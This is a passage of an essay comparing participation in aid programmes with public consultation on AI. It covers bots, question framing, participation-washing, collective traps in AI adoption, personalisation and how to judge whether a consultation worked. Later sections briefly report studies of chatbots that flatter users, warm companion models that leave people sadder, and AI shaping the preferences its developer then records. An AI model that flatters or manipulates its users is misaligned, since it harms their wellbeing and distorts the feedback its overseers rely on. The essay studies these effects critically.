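5 × 200 × $1 × 30 = $30,000 a month.

The same person would earn about $22 on Pew's own panel, which invites people at random and allows each one account. Pew studied opinion polls, and nobody knows how many bots have taken part in AI consultations. The Collective Intelligence Project recruits through a site that pays participants, so it should at least check for them.

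There is good evidence that people who take part in AI consultations differ from those AI affects. It is also plausible that organised groups will steer the results, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from Tay, which was a chatbot, not a consultation.

### How the question shapes the answer

The Moral Machine, an online game, is probably the largest study of what people want from AI. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each player saw a driverless car that was about to kill one of two groups and chose which to spare. Players tended to favour the young over the old and, to a lesser extent, people of higher status over people of lower status.

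But players had to pick one group. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, let people say that the car should treat both groups equally, and most did so for characteristics such as age, sex and status. A carmaker might conclude from the original game that the public wants cars to consider age, but would conclude the opposite from the second study.

Both sets of answers could be true, since someone can want equal treatment and still favour the child if forced to choose. But the researchers decided which of these views people could express when they wrote the options, much as village leaders in Indonesia influenced which projects people could vote for.

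Open questions avoid this, but someone then has to sort the answers. Anthropic used Claude to do this when it interviewed its users. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* tested older models on interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and warned that using them risks introducing bias. A researcher can check for such bias by having people sort a random sample of the same answers.

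Asking a model instead of people doesn't avoid the problem either. According to LMU Munich's *Paper Alert*, researchers compared eight ways of getting models to choose between fixed survey answers. Across 32 million simulated answers, the method substantially affected how well the models matched real people.

The format of a question clearly changes what people appear to want from AI, so this finding from aid is well supported for AI too. But villagers in the Kribhco project could name any problem they liked, and they still left out the police because they didn't think a farming project could help. Similarly, if an AI company asks Kenyan farmers what they need, they may request a better chatbot when they would rather have a road.

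Paid raters provide some indirect evidence of this. Peter and Devlin cite research in which raters under pressure to meet quality requirements put what they thought the client wanted ahead of their own views. But a rater who might lose pay isn't quite like a farmer hoping for help. Researchers could test the idea by having an AI company and an organisation with no connection to AI ask similar farmers the same open question. Until someone does, it is plausible at best that this finding carries over to AI.

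### Consultation without power

Villagers on the Kribhco project had no control over the money, so staff could drop requests that didn't fit their plans. AI companies also keep the final decision when they consult the public, and usually lose little by ignoring what they hear.

Critics call the worst cases "participation-washing". Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, use the term for projects that mislabel other work as participation, carry out participation badly, or use participants' voices to support aims already decided. They point out that the idea is much older than AI. British colonial rulers in Africa governed through local chiefs and presented this as participation. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described an eight-rung ladder of participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle,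 as a form of tokenism, because officials can listen to everyone and still do what they had planned.

AI consultations mostly fit this description. Peter and Devlin conclude that all the efforts they reviewed were consultative and gave participants no power over the final model. They give Anthropic's public constitution as an example, because the company adopted only one of that constitution's principles in later models.

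A company may also change little because the public mostly agrees with it. OpenAI's participants mostly agreed with a model following the company's rules, so even a binding vote might have left most of those rules unchanged. This explanation works less well for Anthropic, because the public's constitution differed a good deal from the company's own.

Critics of participation-washing don't generally want less participation. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation should grow, but that organisers should be clear about whom it benefits. Most of them worked at Google or DeepMind. Those companies have an obvious interest in keeping participation respectable, but working there also gave the researchers a close view of how companies use it. Others, such as Delgado and colleagues, don't think the aim should always be to hand full control or ownership to participants.

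Another reply is to give people authority over an AI system after its launch, when most consultations have ended. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a voice-based system for reporting crises in Malawi. Its designers want local councils to oversee how the system uses data, when the model changes and where it operates. According to the article, travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI budget allows, and meetings can be too slow for an emergency. A council can also leave out the same women who stayed quiet at village meetings. Albrecht similarly suggests that the people represented by simulated refugees like Amina should have the right to change or reject the simulations.

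Evidence from aid gives only limited support to these proposals. Villages that controlled their own grants got useful buildings, but no experiment has compared their choices with what officials would have built. There also seems to be no experiment comparing binding and advisory consultations on AI. The claim that AI consultations change little because participants lack power is therefore plausible but not well supported.

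A company could test this fairly easily. OpenAI, for example, could choose 20 rules that divide the public but involve no serious danger, and promise in advance to follow the majority on ten of them, picked at random. It would treat the public's answers on the other ten as advice, as it does now. If it followed the majority on nearly all of these too, participants would have less reason to demand a binding vote.

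## Which findings from aid do not carry over to AI?

An aid agency that doesn't know what people want can give them the money and let them decide. In Rwanda, cash did more for most families than an elaborate programme that cost the same. This would work for some uses of AI too. A charity that plans to give farmers an AI adviser could offer them its cost in cash instead. But nobody can buy a job market without AI in it, and a worker can't decide on her own not to compete with people who use it.

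### When cash can't buy what people want

In a hypothetical class of five, each pupil could use AI for homework. A pupil who uses it gets better marks, which his parents value at $30. But his four classmates then look worse by comparison, which costs each of their families $10. The table shows what one family gains or loses.

| | No classmates use AI | All four classmates use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Their child uses AI | +$30 | −$10 |
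| Their child doesn't | $0 | −$40 |

Each family is $30 better off if its child uses AI, whatever the other families do. So all five children use it, and every family ends up $10 worse off than if none of them did.

Suppose the school has $25 to spend. If it gives each family $5, the children will keep using AI and each family will still be $5 worse off. Paying the families to stop would cost $30 each, or $150 in total. But if the school can use the $25 to supervise homework so that nobody uses AI, every family will be back at zero. All five families would vote for this, although none would stop on its own.

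A vote can also produce the wrong result because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If one pupil is dyslexic and AI is worth $100 to his family, that family gains $60 when everyone uses it, while the other four families lose $10 each. A ban would still win by four votes to one, but it would leave the five families $20 worse off in total, even before counting the cost of supervision.

Real parents seem to face a milder version of this problem. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 993 American parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager, with real stakes for a few of them. Parents would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. Yet 44% would have preferred that no student could use it. Among parents who had also read about a trial in which pupils did worse in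 maths after relying on AI, 57% preferred this, but the group would pay about as much for the subscription as the other parents. A company that looked only at sales would overestimate how keen these parents were on AI.

Aid also provides shared goods, such as boreholes, and in Shapiro's simulation voting did better than cash for these as budgets grew. *The Right to AI* argues that AI is becoming infrastructure, which people have to manage together. The problem of choosing shared goods may therefore be more common with AI, but it isn't new.

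Researchers can also use money to measure how much people value a shared change, even one they can't buy individually. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,000 American college students, in which TikTok users would pay an average of $55 to keep the app for four weeks. But they would also pay $24 to have it switched off for everyone on their campus, including themselves. The original paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), estimates that TikTok and Instagram make students worse off once the calculation includes the harm of staying off an app that others use. Researchers could ask similar questions about AI in schools. Asking about AI in the whole economy would be harder, because students can picture a month without TikTok much more easily than a job market without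 AI.

### Nobody can map the people a model affects

Village maps, wealth rankings and meetings about who should get aid all depend on people knowing every household, but nobody could list everyone a widely used chatbot affects. A tenant may not know that AI wrote her eviction letter, and her neighbours are even less likely to know.

Some proposals for democratic AI would give a say to everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly, as Steingrüber and Baum (2025) note in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. For a popular chatbot, that could be most of the world. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines stakeholders about as broadly, and concludes that no one can align AI with "the values of humanity" in any useful detail. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues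 (2024) describe a "participatory ceiling", by which they mean that communities can't meaningfully shape a model meant for almost any purpose. They think this is partly because its developers can't predict what it will do or to whom.

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose that people take part in narrower decisions. For example, patients and doctors could agree on rules and shared tools for AI in reproductive health, and a clinic's patients could then help shape a chatbot that answers questions about fertility. The clinic knows who its patients are, so it can consult them much as an aid project can consult a village. But the patients couldn't fix the faults that the chatbot would inherit from the general model it is built on. This approach also wouldn't help the tenant, because her landlord used an ordinary chatbot that nobody had adapted for housing.

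Researchers without a list of affected people can also survey a random sample of the whole country. This works well for effects that reach many people, such as job losses, but badly for rare ones. If one adult in 1,000 has received an eviction letter written by AI, a survey of 2,000 adults will include about two of them.

Even in a village, basic facts about residents can be hard to establish. In Central Java, neighbours couldn't say who had recently suffered a setback, and in Malawi nobody could agree on how many households there were. Lacking a village is still a real disadvantage for AI researchers, but it matters more for deciding who should get help than for learning what people want.

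### What developers can learn from use

The broken feedback loop in aid applies much less to people who use AI, because they can switch to another chatbot if they dislike one, whereas villagers who dislike a well can't take their money elsewhere. On 28 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate (Lee 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude overtook it in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). The uninstall figure doesn't show what share of users left, but OpenAI could see the reaction within a day. These users were objecting to a deal that would mostly affect other people, so users can sometimes act on behalf of non-users, at least when a decision makes the news.

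Developers can also compare what users say with what they choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as accuracy and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. Features that the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely linked to the ratings as the researchers' text measures of the seven qualities. A developer with only the survey would have missed them. Still, people who said they cared more about a quality tended to favour models that other participants thought were good at it.

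People's use of AI can still be a misleading sign of what they want. Some parents pay for AI because other children have it, and some students use TikTok because their friends do. People may also keep wanting something that they enjoy less and less. In a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some versions warm and had them act as if they wanted a relationship, and made others cold and formal. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. People who talked to the warm versions were nevertheless sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. The four weeks of conversation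 had no measurable benefit for their mental health or social life.

A company that trained its model on people's first reactions would have made it too warm. Helpfulness ratings were steadier, so developers may be able to trust them more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the deeper problem that an AI system can shape the preferences its developer then records. If a chatbot has made people want its company, their continued use is poor evidence that it is good for them.

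*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Participants who didn't know which model they had used were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to continue with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o, though not because they wanted more flattery. The results are consistent with companies already offering about as much flattery as users like. But that amount may not be good for them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred a flattering model that made them less willing to end a quarrel.

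Aid agencies also learn from what people do, such as when pregnant women in Kenya took free bed nets and used them. AI companies have the advantage of getting this kind of information every day from millions of people, but none of it comes from people who don't use their products.

In a Gallup poll that Sanders (2026) describes, many American workers who don't use AI said they preferred to work without it, had ethical objections or worried about privacy. A company can't use its records to distinguish these people from those who have never heard of its product. Using AI also doesn't mean accepting its decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, but that people are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them.

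The TikTok experiment shows how much difference non-users can make. When Bursztyn and colleagues included students who didn't use the app, the average amount students would pay to switch it off rose from $24 to $43.

### Judging systems that don't exist yet

The advice to let people try something and then ask again is useful only for AI that already exists. Most villagers know what a well does, and Kenyan families had a year to try a new bed net before researchers offered them another, but nobody can try an AI system that a company hopes to build in five years. By the time people have experienced a system that changes a job market, it may be too late to refuse it, much as a family can't try being displaced by a dam before deciding whether to accept it.

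If researchers ask anyway, people may make up an opinion on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where people gave inconsistent feedback on chatbot answers. They seemed to have no preference about generic content such as greetings, and on questions about values they seemed to form a preference as they answered. The study can't show how common this is, because it looked only at inconsistent feedback.

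Opinions about AI policy can also change quickly. In the experiment with parents, a short account of one trial raised support for keeping AI away from students by 13 percentage points. The parents may have been reacting sensibly to new evidence, but whoever chooses the evidence has a lot of influence over the result.

Advocates of public participation think this worry is exaggerated. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* says ordinary people have successfully taken part in "high-stakes, highly technical" discussions of global policy, and draws on experience with climate change. People can probably follow a debate about AI too if they have time and access to experts. It is less clear whether they can predict how they would feel about living with the result.

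Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet, which says that a large group will almost always choose correctly by majority vote if its members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The majority of a group of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. With an unfamiliar technology, it is hard to know whether people, including experts, are more likely to be right than wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input.

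People can often answer questions about AI without predicting the technology, as with Wein's question about whether AI should decide who gets welfare. Aid researchers also had to ask about unfamiliar things, such as small changes in the risk of death. Asking people which powers they would give a machine is probably more useful than asking which future machine they would like.

### A different model for each user

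Findings about village elites and majority votes matter less for AI where each person can have her own version. A village that can afford only one well has to choose a place for it, and people who live far away lose out. A chatbot can give blunt answers to one person and gentle answers to another, so users have less reason to fight over how it behaves. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that training one model on everyone's combined feedback serves some users better than others, and suggests that companies might do better to personalise their models.

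Competition could help as well. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider companies with their own motives, such as a drug maker whose AI system recommends its own products to doctors. They prove that, under certain conditions, every doctor can do almost as well as she would with a system designed only to serve her interests. Each company must adapt its system to each doctor, and the companies' biases must differ enough that some mix of their aims matches what she wants. If each company has to offer everyone the same system, all users can end up with useless advice.

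But in this model, what a user gains depends only on her own action and the facts of the situation, so the model leaves out how other people's actions affect her. A landlord who wants a frightening eviction letter would get an excellent one, and the theorem does not account for its effect on the tenant who receives it.

Personalisation also does less in practice than one might expect, so chatbots currently differ less from shared aid, such as a well, than they seem to. Chen and colleagues found that information about a person improved predictions of which answer that person would choose by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general like improved them by 1.11 points. The typical participant had only six conversations, so a company with years of records might do better. Aid can be personal too, since families who receive cash can each buy different things.

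Advice to one person often affects someone else. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. When the model had personal information about them, 78% later said they had followed its advice, compared with 74% when it didn't. The study collected no reports from their partners or colleagues on how the advice had worked out.

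In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Most of the changes the study found came from repeated use rather than personalisation. The paper describes the effects of personalised AI on users' relationships with other people as largely unexamined.

Users can also affect each other through a shared model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures this by comparing two versions of a model:

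effect of Ann on Ben = Ben's benefit if Ann's data are included − Ben's benefit if they are left out.

If Ann is a landlord whose feedback makes the model more willing to threaten tenants, and Ben is a tenant, the effect is negative. But calculating it requires knowing what Ben wants, and he may never have used the model.

Many researchers want limits on personalisation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that it can reinforce what people already believe. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how a person and her AI assistant could go on agreeing while both lose touch with the norms around them, so that she keeps using it but does worse in life. Even *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training models on more diverse preferences, doesn't recommend that models follow all of them. The same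 limits apply to everyone, so people will disagree about them much as villagers disagree about where to put a well.

### How would anyone know that a consultation worked?

Aid researchers can measure what families eat, earn or own to test whether a programme helped. There is no agreed measure of whether a consultation made an AI system better for people. Companies mostly report how many people took part and how much they agreed. Like a count of latrines built, these figures don't show whether people benefited.

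Steingrüber and Baum point out that supporters of democratic AI still have to show that people would be better off having a say than leaving the decisions to experts. Experts may be biased against some groups, but people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. The evidence from aid can't settle this because it also seems to lack a comparison of how people fare under each approach.

The lack of an agreed measure may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Luettgau and colleagues used ordinary questions about wellbeing and found that people who had received personal advice from AI were no better off two to three weeks later than people who had chatted with it about their hobbies. Researchers could use the same questions to compare a model the public had helped shape with one it hadn't. Aid researchers never fully agreed on what to measure either. Indonesian villagers and economists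 had different ideas of poverty, and GiveWell is still unsure how to weigh lives against income, but agencies learned something from both kinds of research.

A government that planned to use AI to assess welfare claims could run a trial in which claimants at a randomly chosen half of its local offices helped write the system's rules, while officials wrote the rules for the other offices. Researchers would then check how many eligible people each office had wrongly refused, how long appeals took, and how much claimants' families were spending six months later. The trial would follow everyone who made a claim, including people who never use the software. If the two groups of offices did equally well, officials could no longer argue that consultation leads to worse decisions, and claimants might still want a say in the rules they have to live under.
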